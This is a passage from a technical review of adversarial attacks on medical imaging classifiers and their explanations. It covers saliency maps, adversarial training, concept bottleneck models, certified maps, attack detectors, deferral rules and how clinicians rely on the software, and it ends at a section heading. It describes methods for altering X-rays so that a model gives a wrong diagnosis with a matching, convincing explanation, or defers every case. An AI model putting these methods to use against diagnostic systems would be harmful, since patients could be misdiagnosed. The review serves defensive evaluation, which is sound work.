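| Only the pneumonia | 0.6 | 0.6 | The pneumonia |
| Both, in proportion to their brightness | 1.0 | 1.0 | A copy of the image |

The model that uses the label is more robust than the one that uses the pneumonia, and its map has higher alignment. If both clues predicted pneumonia equally well in the training data, robust training would tend to favour the label, because an attacker has to make a larger change to erase it. A map that copied the image would have the highest possible alignment but give a radiologist no new information.

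Alignment also depends on how a file stores the image, and some X-ray files invert black and white. For an image with a white first pixel and a black second one, the two-pixel model's alignment is 0.89. If the file inverts the image and an engineer adjusts the weights to match, the alignment falls to 0.45, although every score and distance stays the same.

Etmann and colleagues warn against treating alignment as interpretability, partly because black pixels, which have a value of 0, add nothing to the sum used to calculate alignment, even if the map correctly marks the absence of something there as important. A pneumothorax, which looks dark on an X-ray, could therefore count for too little, as it does in integrated gradients with a black baseline. They still expect maps to be easier to interpret when alignment is higher in the parts of an image that distinguish the classes. Whether those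 parts are diseased tissue depends on what the model learned.

### Six radiologists rate the maps

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough medical test of whether robust training improves explanations, in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They also tested a remedy for the loss of accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training.

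The remedy concerns batch normalisation, a standard step between the layers of a network. It subtracts the average of the values in the current batch of images, divides by their spread and then applies a scale and shift that the network has learned. Attacked images produce different averages and spreads from clean ones, so a single scale and shift has to be a compromise. Dual batch normalisation gives the network two sets, one for clean images (c) and one for attacked images (a), while all the other weights θ are shared:

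minimise over θ, c and a the average of [ L(x, y; θ, c) + the maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ, a) over every δ within ε ]

For each batch, the training program makes attacked copies of the images with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), changing each pixel by at most 0.005. It runs the clean images through the network with the first set and the attacked copies with the second, then adds the two losses and adjusts the weights.

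Han and colleagues trained the same network design, a ResNet-50, in three ways: normally, with ordinary adversarial training, and with dual batch normalisation. They did this for three collections:

- 191,027 chest radiographs, with a separate test set of 202 on which three radiologists had agreed the diagnosis
- 917 MRI scans of knees, some with a torn ligament
- 888 CT scans of the chest, from which they cut out small patches showing lung tumours.

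Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the knee and CT images and lowered it less on the much larger chest dataset. With dual batch normalisation, the AUC did not differ significantly from that of normal training on any of the three datasets. This is limited evidence of equal accuracy, because Han and colleagues set the significance threshold at P < 0.001, and at that threshold a moderate loss can easily go undetected in a test set of 202 radiographs. Both kinds of adversarial training also did worse than normal training on pneumonia, which was present in only 2.4% of the chest dataset.

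They then tested the chest models on 22,433 radiographs from another institution, the US National Institutes of Health. The model with dual batch normalisation was again nearly as accurate as the normally trained one, and more accurate than the one given ordinary adversarial training. It was slightly less accurate for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partly collapsed lungs. This external test did not assess the quality of the maps.

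To test the maps, six radiologists independently looked at 100 images from each collection, with a gradient map from each of the three models. They rated how well the map would guide a radiologist to the disease, from 0 for no relation to 5 for a clear and unambiguous one. The mean ratings were:

| Images | Normal training | Ordinary adversarial training | Dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
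| Chest radiographs | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but the maps were almost useless to begin with. Even the best average was only 2.69 on the radiologists' scale, where 2 means a "doubtful" moderate relation between the map and the disease, and 3 means a definite but partial one.

The source of the improvement also varies. On chest and CT images, most of it came from adversarial training itself. On knee images, adversarial training raised the rating by only 0.25, and adding dual batch normalisation raised it by another 1.43. The knee result suggests that robustness alone does not make maps clear. A model may also need to be accurate, since the knee model lost a good deal of accuracy in adversarial training, but the CT model did too and its maps still improved.

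Adversarial training also shows the network many more altered images, which alone might improve the maps. To test this, Han and colleagues trained chest models on images with random noise instead. One radiologist rated 100 maps from each model, and the average ratings were 1.14 with weak noise, 1.35 with strong noise and 2.14 with adversarial training. Han and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, not the extra images, makes the maps clear.

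The control supports a more modest conclusion, because strong random noise may have achieved half of the improvement (0.78 of 1.57 points). This estimate assumes that the normally trained model, which the radiologist did not rate in this comparison, would again have scored 0.57. Adversarial training still did better, but a developer could get part of the benefit from noise, which adds almost no computation.

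All six raters were co-authors, according to a preprint with the same title (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2020), and one of them, Daniel Truhn, had helped to devise the study. Hiding the names of the models would not have removed the risk of bias, because anyone who knew the hypothesis could tell a speckled map from a clear one. A difference of two points is probably too large for bias alone to explain, but the half-point advantage of dual batch normalisation on chest radiographs is less certain.

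### Two paths through one network

A network with dual batch normalisation is in effect two networks that share most of their weights. The program sends images through either a clean path or a robust path, each with its own scale and shift. Han and colleagues report accuracy from the clean path and robustness from the robust path.

Han and colleagues compared the values in different layers of each network. After ordinary adversarial training, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, carried nearly the same information, as if the network had become much shallower. The robust path showed the same pattern, while the clean path looked like a normally trained network. The loss also changed much more smoothly with the image on the robust path, and the researchers credit this smoothness for the resistance to attacks.

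They do not state in their main text which path produced the maps that the radiologists rated, and both possibilities weaken the argument. If it was the clean path, the clear maps came from a calculation that may not resist attacks, so robustness did not make them clear. If it was the robust path, the maps explain one calculation while another makes the diagnosis. They would then not be faithful explanations of the diagnosis, much like a map from Dombrowski's smoothed copy of a network.

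A hospital also has to choose a path for each image without knowing whether someone has attacked it. The clean path preserves accuracy, but an attacker can design changes for that path. The robust path gives protection, but probably loses as much accuracy as ordinary adversarial training. The hospital could use a detector to send suspicious images down the robust path, but an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too, as others did with Roth's.

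A later study that shares several authors with Han's, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022), found that the two paths of dual batch normalisation gave no more protection than ordinary adversarial training. The networks classified kidney cancers into three types, and were trained on slides from 897 patients and tested on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. PGD with a budget of 0.0015 lowered the AUC of a normally trained network from 0.960 to 0.429. After ordinary adversarial training, the AUC was 0.954 on clean slides and 0.932 under the same attack. Dual batch normalisation gave 0.946 on clean slides, which is within the margin of error of the other two networks' results. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that both defences require precise knowledge of the type of attack.

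A vision transformer in the same study kept an AUC of 0.827 under that attack without any robust training. After attacks, the highlighted area in the Grad-CAM maps spread out for the normally trained network but did not visibly change for the transformer. This suggests that a network's design can also help keep its maps stable under attack, although the maps were compared by eye.

### Fractures and the experts' marks

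Han's ratings depend on the radiologists' impressions. In *Secure Diagnostics* (2025), Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues instead measured whether maps covered fractures that experts had marked. They took six networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of image models by their resistance to attacks. Five had gone through robust training on ImageNet photographs and one had not. The researchers froze each network and trained only a new final layer, using 9,246 X-rays labelled as fractured or not.

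They tested accuracy on 506 other X-rays, with and without a PGD attack of 4/255 per pixel. They made the maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on an X-ray with its activity on a reference image. They evaluated the maps on 69 X-rays from this test set on which experts had marked a fracture with points. Coverage is the share of these points that fall within the brightest 15% of the map.

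| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, gradient | Coverage, integrated gradients | Coverage, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 62.7% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 59.1% | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 60.9% | 52.4% | 58.5% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 40.5% | 24.8% | 28.3% |
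| Standard (no robust training) | 93.5% | 0% | 25.8% | 10.6% | not reported |

Marking 15% of the pixels at random would cover about 15% of the points. The standard network's integrated gradients map covered fewer than that, while the most robust network's maps covered more than half of the points with every method. Najafi and colleagues conclude that the explanations of more robust models agree better with clinicians.

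The table supports a link between robustness and better explanations, but not a consistent one. Revisiting ranks fourth for robustness, yet two of its three maps cover the fractures better than those of Swin and NIG. For the gradient maps, the rank correlation between accuracy under attack and coverage is 0.83. With only six networks, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in 17.

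It is also unclear whether robustness caused the difference. The standard network is a ResNet, whereas Swin and Light are transformers, and the standard network was also the least accurate on clean images. A fairer test would train the same design with and without attacks. The networks were also frozen, so their inner layers learned to detect edges and shapes only from everyday photographs, not from images of bones. A map that only traces the edges of bones would cover many fractures.

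The researchers got the 69 images by removing rotated and duplicate ones. About half of the 506 test X-rays showed fractures, so roughly 250 images seem to have come from 69 different X-rays. If copies of test images are also in the training data, the accuracy figures are too high. The robustness figures come from a single attack with ten steps, and a stronger or different attack might change the ranking.

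The paper is inconsistent about who marked the fractures. The abstract mentions one orthopaedic surgeon, the introduction a practising radiologist, and the results two experienced orthopaedic surgeons. Every coverage figure is measured against these marks, and the paper gives no measure of how closely two experts would have agreed on them.

### What everyday photographs add

Larger comparisons exist for everyday photographs. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared five network designs, each with and without adversarial training, which avoided the main weakness of the fracture study. The study used nine methods to compute maps for 2,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how well each map located the main object.

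Maps based directly on pixel gradients (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP) located the object significantly better when the network was robust. There was no significant difference with Grad-CAM and a related method, or with methods such as LIME that cover or blur parts of the image.

The medical results, Han's ratings and Najafi's coverage figures, both come from gradient-type maps, where an improvement was to be expected. A hospital whose software displays Grad-CAM maps might see no improvement from adversarial training, and its model would still be less accurate. In Nourelahi's comparison, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs from 76% to 56%.

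The result also makes it less clear why gradient maps improve. Covering part of an image tests fairly directly whether the model needs that part. If robust and ordinary networks give similar results in this test, they may rely on largely the same regions, and robust training may mainly remove speckle from the gradient. The evidence is indirect, because covering whole regions cannot show whether two networks use different fine patterns within the same region.

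Nourelahi and colleagues also tested two networks trained with AdvProp, which normalises clean and attacked images separately, as Han's dual batch normalisation does. The AdvProp networks' maps located objects better than those of ordinary networks but worse than those of fully robust ones, whereas Han's study got its best maps from dual batch normalisation. The two results may differ because of the images, the measure or the normalisation path used to produce the maps.

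Deletion tests do not show which networks have the more faithful maps, because the scores also depend on how confident each network is. Robust networks tend to be less confident. The ResNet-50's average confidence was 0.56 after adversarial training and 0.89 without it. A confidence curve that starts lower has a smaller area beneath it regardless of the map, and across the networks, deletion scores had a correlation of 0.88 with average confidence. Robust networks therefore scored better on the deletion test, where a smaller area is better, and worse on the insertion test, where a larger area is better.

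Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, looked at stability in March 2026. They start from a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where H is a smooth curve such as the one that turns z into a score. For two similar images x and x′, they prove that

‖map(x′) − map(x)‖ ≤ (largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Adversarial training tends to shrink the weights, so by this formula it should make the map more stable. Experiments on full networks tested this with pictures of clothes, small photographs from CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The experiments measured sparsity, which is near 0 if a map spreads importance evenly over the image and near 1 if it concentrates it on a few pixels. They also measured output instability, which is how much a map changes relative to the change in the model's output. The table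 gives the results for gradient maps.

| Images | Sparsity, ordinary | Sparsity, adversarial | Instability, ordinary | Instability, adversarial | Instability, adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less when the researchers added random noise to the images. But output instability worsened on all three collections. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which maps can shift even though the output hardly changes. They recovered some of the lost stability by slightly blurring the values after the first block of layers during adversarial training.

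The trade-off may partly come from how instability is measured. Suppose that noise changes an ordinary model's map by 10% and its output by 0.5, a ratio of 0.20. After adversarial training, the same noise might change the map by 6% and the output by 0.2, a ratio of 0.30. The map is steadier, but the ratio is worse because the change in the output fell proportionally more. This would explain how the maps could improve under noise but deteriorate on output instability. For a clinician comparing two scans of the same patient, the change in the map itself probably matters more than the ratio.

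Accuracy again fell considerably, from 96% to 71% on ImageNette and by about ten points on the other two datasets. None of the images were medical, so the figures are weak evidence of how large these effects would be on radiographs.

### How far each step holds

Robust training makes models rely less on fragile patterns, as the tests by Mouton and colleagues showed. But it only affects patterns that an attacker could erase within the training budget, so the budget determines which patterns count as fragile. With the budget of 0.1 per pixel that Bhusal and colleagues used for images of clothes, an attacker can erase a nodule that is 0.10 brighter than the lung around it, and a model trained on such attacks would learn to ignore nodules of that kind. Han's budget of 0.005 per pixel is too small to erase such a nodule.

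The claim that the remaining patterns are the ones experts use is the weakest part of the argument. The preprint by Han and colleagues describes a model that relies on a hospital department's tag on the X-ray instead of signs of disease. A printed tag differs from its background by far more than 0.005, so adversarial training with perturbations up to that size does not penalize the model for using the tag. A simple, direct test would be to add a tag to most of the pneumonia images, train one model normally and one adversarially, and then cover the tag. None of the studies of robust training discussed here did this.

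The claim is weaker still for data other than images. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, notes that robust features in images are often easier for people to interpret, but that other kinds of data lack this match between what is robust and what people can perceive. For such data, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. Results for radiographs therefore may not apply to software that analyzes ECGs or laboratory values.

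Gradient maps from robust models mark disease more often, and the medical studies agree on this despite their flaws. These studies measured plausibility, but neither Han et al. nor Najafi et al. ran a deletion or randomisation test to check whether the models used the marked areas.

No one has yet tested whether clinicians can judge the output better with such maps. Han and colleagues call it an open question whether their maps improve diagnosis. A map can help a radiologist catch errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong, and none of these studies compared maps for right and wrong answers. Bhusal and colleagues computed their measures only on images that every model had classified correctly.

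They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that a map made them trust the model's answer. The rating rose from 2.02 for ordinary training to 3.08 for adversarial training. The students did not have to decide whether the answer was right, so the extra trust may have been unjustified. In a clinic, a clear outline around a harmless shadow could make a false alarm more convincing.

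## Systems designed to be both robust and interpretable

Adversarial training protects a model's answer, and any improvement in its saliency maps is a side effect. Other designs aim at robustness, interpretability or both from the start. Many of these, including the following two, protect the diagnosis but do not deal with attacks on the explanation. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) uses an autoencoder to clean children's chest X-rays before they reach a pneumonia model. Attacks lowered the model's accuracy by up to 67%, and cleaning raised it by up to 16%. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) adds random filters and noise to a network that combines several kinds of scan.

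### From image to named features to diagnosis

In a concept-based model, a network gives the image a score between 0 and 1 for each named clinical feature, or concept, and a much simpler model calculates the diagnosis from those scores. The best-known version is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 and in which all information from the image reaches the diagnosis through the concepts.

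Suppose that a model for skin photographs scores three concepts: an asymmetric shape (a), an irregular border (b) and several colours (c). It then calculates

z = 3a + 3b + 2c − 5

and turns z into a melanoma score with the usual formula. For one mole, the network predicts a = 0.7, b = 0.1 and c = 0.6, so z is −1.4 and the score is 0.20. A dermatologist looks at the photograph, sees a ragged border and changes b to 1. Now z is 1.3 and the score is 0.79. She has found the mistake behind the wrong answer and corrected it, which she could not do with a heat map.

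Researchers who call such models robust often mean that they cope with distribution shift. In *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for useful features of each disease and used a medical vision-language model to score them on chest X-rays. In one experiment, all the normal training images came from patients aged 16 or under and all the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over, while the test images had the opposite pattern. A classifier that used image features directly was right 9.4% of the time, because it had learned to recognise age. A classifier that used the scores instead was right 50.7% of the time.

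That is a large improvement, but with two possible answers it is only about chance level. The concept model had largely stopped relying on age but had not learned to recognise disease. It did better when the misleading clue was the patient's sex, with 79.6% against 71.6%. Yan and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) takes its concepts from medical documents and reports that the resulting models are more robust to changes of hospital or patient group than fine-tuned vision transformers. However, concepts can be misleading. Enouen and Galhotra, in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, point out that automatically generated concepts may fail in some groups of patients. They remove such concepts using expert feedback and retrain the model. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement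 for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, mask misleading concepts without retraining.

### Stable Vision Concept Transformers

Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, tried to protect the diagnosis and the concepts together. Their definition of a stable model has two conditions, which must hold for every altered input x′ within a distance R of the original x:

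overlap of the k most important concepts for x and x′ ≥ β

difference between the predictions for x and x′ ≤ γ

For example, with k = 5 and β = 0.8, at least four of the top five concepts must stay the same. To do this, the system adds random noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise), and repeats the process several times.

The stable model's accuracy on unaltered images was within 0.3 percentage points of an ordinary vision transformer's on all four datasets. Hu and colleagues then attacked it with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 10/255, or 4% of the brightness range. "Concept change" in the table is the length of the change in the concept-score vector divided by the vector's original length, so lower is better.

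| Images | Accuracy, ordinary concept model | Accuracy, stable model | Concept change, ordinary | Concept change, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 88.7% | 97.2% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Chest CT (COVID-19) | 65.1% | 71.7% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Blood cells | 75.6% | 92.7% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Retinal scans | 90.6% | 98.5% | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The concepts became much steadier on skin images but hardly any steadier on chest CT. However, the attack was probably weak. The ordinary concept model had no defence, yet it still classified 88.7% of the attacked skin images correctly, whereas PGD had reduced Mouton's undefended models to almost 0% with less than half this budget. A stronger attack might also defeat the stable model. Repeated random noise can block ordinary PGD in the same way as the erratic defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke by averaging gradients.

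Hu and colleagues also prove that their definition holds if the noise is strong enough, but the proof covers much smaller changes than the experiment. At the default noise level of 8/255, R is about 0.06 in pixel units, even for a prediction made with 99% confidence, whereas changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 10/255 gives a length of about 15.

To preserve accuracy, the stable model's final layer receives image features as well as concept scores, so the model is also not a strict bottleneck. Such a model could use the printed label on a mobile X-ray without the label appearing among its concepts. Clinicians can still correct a concept, and Hu and colleagues show a lung scan for which this fixed the diagnosis. They also show that an incorrect change to a concept can turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

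### How an attack produces a convincing rationale

The skin model with three concepts can go wrong in several ways. In this example, a concept counts as present if its score is above 0.5.

| Image | Asymmetric shape | Irregular border | Several colours | Melanoma score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original melanoma | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Wrong diagnosis with matching concepts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
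| Same diagnosis, different concepts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Wrong diagnosis, same concepts present | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the screen displays a diagnosis of a benign mole and gives a symmetrical shape and a regular border as the reasons. A dermatologist would give the same reasons for leaving a mole alone, so the explanation makes the wrong diagnosis more believable. She can still notice the error, because the pixel changes are invisible and so the photograph still shows a ragged border. But she has to compare each concept with the photograph, and some concepts are much harder to judge by eye than a border.

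Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, describes this attack for skin lesions but tests it on photographs of 15 bird species with 312 concepts. A defence called SPECTRA rewards the model during training if flipping its answer requires a large change in the concept scores. Sridhar reports that it raised the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and reduced accuracy by at most 2.2%.

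The second figure cannot be the smallest change in concept scores that alters the model's answer. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. The model still distinguished between species, so replacing one bird's scores with those of another species would change its answer. The formula is probably wrong for models trained this way, and the defence remains unproven even for birds.

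Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, ran the attack in the third row on knee X-rays. Their model predicts ten features, such as bone spurs, and then an arthritis grade. The attack had to leave the grade unchanged. It flipped 62% of the targeted features, meaning that it moved their values by more than 2. An ordinary attack, which does not target the features, flipped none, so a developer who tested only with such attacks would have missed the weakness. A false report of large bone spurs could lead to unnecessary treatment even when the grade is correct.

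*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) gives an algorithm for the attack in the fourth row. It runs PGD against the diagnosis and reverses or shrinks any pixel change that is about to flip a concept. Showing exact concept scores instead of ticks would reveal some of these attacks, since three scores of 0.55 would look less certain.

*Birds look like cars* (2025) is more optimistic about concept bottlenecks. It argues that, because people have labelled the concepts in advance, these models resist a kind of manipulation that fools prototype networks, which explain an answer by pointing to similar training examples. The argument is about tampering with the model, so it does not contradict Sinha's results, which come from altered images.

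### Training that penalises changes in the explanation

Sinha and colleagues also used adversarial training to build a more robust knee model, with attacks that target the concepts instead of the diagnosis. This reduced the share of flipped features to 1–5%. If the diagnosis depends only on the concepts, keeping them stable should protect it too, although the attack results cover only the concepts.

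The same idea works for saliency maps. A general objective that covers both the answer and the map is

minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x), y) + the maximum of ( λ₁ L(f(x + δ), y) + λ₂ D(map(x), map(x + δ)) ) over every δ within ε ]

D measures how much the map changes, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight training gives to the answer and the map under attack. If λ₂ is 0, this is adversarial training with clean images added. If λ₁ is 0, training protects only the map, which can be harmful because an attack that flips the answer should also change the map, and a steady map would hide the failure. The penalty on the map therefore makes sense only when the answer stays the same, so both terms are needed.

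Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, argue that the usual choices for D measure the wrong thing, because people look mainly at the brightest parts of a map. In one of their examples, an altered map was closer to the original by ordinary distance but shared only 36% of its 50 top pixels. A more distant map shared 92%. Their method, R2ET, therefore protects the ranking:

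minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x), y) − λ₁ × (gaps in importance between the top k pixels and the rest) + λ₂ × (curvature of the model at x) ]

Large gaps between pixels' importance scores make it hard for an unimportant pixel to overtake an important one, and low curvature means the slopes change slowly as the image changes. Training does not require searching for an attack on every image, so it takes much less computation. R2ET protects the explanation, but the diagnosis would need a separate defence because the training objective assesses it only on unaltered images.

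### Certified explanations

Randomised smoothing can also give a guarantee for a saliency map. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, compute maps for many noisy copies of an image. In each map they set the most important pixels to 1 and the rest to 0, and then they average the results. Each pixel's value h is then the share of copies in which it was important. With the pixels ranked by h, at least i of the top K stay in the top K after any change of length ρ if

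Φ(Φ⁻¹(h of pixel i) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h of pixel 2K − i

Suppose K = 100, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, and the pixel ranked 60th was important in 80% of the copies. The left side is Φ(0.84 − 0.30), or about 0.71. If the pixel ranked 140th was important in at most 70% of the copies, at least 60 of the top 100 pixels are safe.

The guarantee again covers only tiny changes. Levine and colleagues report bounds for changes of length ρ = 0.03 to ImageNet photographs. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, such a change moves each value by about a fiftieth of one grey level. The method also needs 8,192 noisy copies of the image, because the 50 that SmoothGrad normally uses give estimates too rough for any useful bound. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels, so a viewer can see which parts of the map are guaranteed.

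All these certificates concern stability, so a certified map still needs a test of faithfulness.

### Using explanations to detect altered inputs

If an attack disturbs a model's explanation as well as changing its answer, the disturbance can be used to detect the attack. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* tried this in 2019 with SHAP values for a network's internal units. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021) applied the idea to medical data in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*. They computed SHAP maps, with and without attacks, for a model that finds enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and trained several attack detectors on the maps.

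A detector trained on both genuine and attacked maps was 100% accurate when tested on the same attack, but only 55% or 65% accurate on a different one, where guessing would give 50%. A second type of detector learned to reconstruct genuine maps and flagged those it reconstructed badly. It was 85% to 88% accurate whichever attack was used. On two sets of electronic health records, this more general detector was only 66% and 53% accurate. The best results on those records, 77% and 81%, came from a detector trained on the attack used in the test.

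Half the test images were altered. If only one X-ray in 1,000 were altered, a detector that correctly classified 88% of both altered and unaltered X-rays would raise about 136 false alarms for each altered one it caught. Enlarged hearts appeared in 40% of the X-rays that the tested detector misjudged, compared with 29% of those in the dataset.

Watson and Al Moubayed left attacks that also control the SHAP map to future work. Zhang, Chao and colleagues showed in radiology experiments that such attacks work on other kinds of map. Ashraf and colleagues describe a method that hides an attack's traces inside the network and that evaded detectors on X-rays and retinal photographs. Changes in image texture might be harder to hide. Balli and colleagues found that successful attacks on their CT network consistently changed certain texture measurements, although most overall image statistics stayed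 stable. Nobody has shown that a texture-based detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

### When the software should defer

Software does not have to answer every case. In deferral, it withholds its answer and passes the case to a person. A simple rule combines three checks and defers if any of them fails:

- **Uncertainty:** the score is too close to the decision threshold.
- **Robustness:** too many noisy copies of the image get a different answer. MedRDF, a method that Ashraf and colleagues review, takes a majority vote over such copies and reports a confidence value alongside the diagnosis.
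- **Explanation:** the map or the concepts change too much between copies, or contradict the diagnosis.

Suppose that a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 60 wrong. A hospital adds the checks one at a time, with these invented but plausible results:

| Checks in use | Cases deferred | Errors let through | Error rate in cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Uncertainty | 100 | 30 | 3.3% |
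| Uncertainty and robustness | 150 | 22 | 2.6% |
| All three | 250 | 18 | 2.4% |

The first 100 deferrals catch 30 errors, the next 50 catch eight and the last 100 catch four. Deferring another 100 cases at random would have caught two or three, so the explanation check adds little for ordinary errors. This is a realistic worry, because the plausibility of maps did little to help predict errors in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. Each deferred case also takes staff time, and the clinician who reads it may make the same mistake as the software.

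An attacker who alters an image, however, can easily push a wrong score far from the threshold, which defeats the uncertainty check. The other two checks may still catch the attack if the attacker doesn't know about them, but an attacker who does can search for changes that pass all three. Someone who wanted to disrupt a hospital could instead alter images so that the software defers nearly every case.

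### A joint test

A system that claims to be both robust and interpretable should, at a minimum, go through the following tests, with the same model and settings throughout:

1. Measure accuracy on unaltered images against an ordinary model of the same design.
2. Attack the diagnosis, using several strong methods designed with the defence in mind.
3. Attack the explanation while the diagnosis stays the same.
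4. Attack both together, so that the system gives a wrong diagnosis with an explanation that supports it.
5. Check faithfulness, for instance by planting a printed label in the training images and seeing whether the explanation reveals that the model uses it.
6. Count the cases deferred and the errors let through in each test, and let the attacker target the deferral rule.

The budget should also go beyond small changes to each pixel. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that the more demanding question is whether an attacker can make a classifier fail with an image that still looks plausible as an X-ray.

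Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, supply the fourth test. Their attack looks for an image x′ within the budget that makes this sum small:

L(f(x′), wrong diagnosis) + λ ‖map(x′) − chosen map‖²

The first part of the attack pulls the model's answer towards the attacker's choice, and the second does the same for the explanation map. The attack worked against four types of explanation, including on skin cancer images, and the resulting maps looked very similar to those of the unaltered images. The attacker needed full access to the model and the explanation program. An image designed to fool one type of explanation often failed to fool another, so comparing different types gives some protection against an attacker who has prepared for only one.

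The designs that aim to protect an explanation, or to make use of one, have gone through only parts of this test:

| Design | What it aims to protect | Attacks used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Diagnosis and concepts | Ordinary PGD on medical images |
| Sinha and colleagues | Concepts | Concepts attacked, diagnosis kept, on knee X-rays |
| Sridhar | Concepts and answer | Calculated changes to concept scores, on birds |
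| Chen and colleagues | Saliency map | Map attacked, answer kept |
| Watson and Al Moubayed | Diagnosis, by detection | Two ordinary attacks on X-rays, one on health records |

Zhang and Wang's group went furthest, by training the explanation program on joint attacks. They say only that this defence may make explanations more robust, and it leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before. There are no published results for a joint attack on the diagnosis and the explanation for any of the medical designs in the table.

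## How explanations change what clinicians decide

Even a system that passed all six tests could contribute to a wrong diagnosis, because in most roles a clinician reads its output and then decides. An explanation helps only if it leads to appropriate reliance, which means following the software when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

### Why trust is the wrong target

Every case that a clinician reads with software ends in one of four ways:

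| | Clinician follows the software | Clinician overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right | Right answer | Right answer lost (under-reliance) |
| Software is wrong | Error gets through (over-reliance) | Error caught |

A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Its opposite is algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it came from a machine. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, describes both.

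Suppose that software classifies 100 X-rays as normal or abnormal and is right about 80 of them. Two doctors use it:

| | Dr A | Dr B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All answers followed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Final diagnoses correct | 92 | 68 |

Both doctors trust the software equally, in that they follow it equally often, but Dr A makes a quarter as many mistakes. If Dr B always followed it, she would get 80 cases right, the same as the software alone. To do better, she has to catch some of its errors.

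When there are only two possible answers, the clinician's accuracy is

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the software's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that the clinician follows, and w is the share of its wrong answers that the clinician follows. Suppose an explanation makes people follow the software 5 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right. With a at 80%, their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the researchers had chosen test cases on which the software was wrong half the time, the same explanation would have made no difference. A rise in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people catch errors. Researchers need to report r and w separately.

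Most studies of explanations measure something other than their effect on clinicians' decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

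### How far a wrong suggestion pulls a reader

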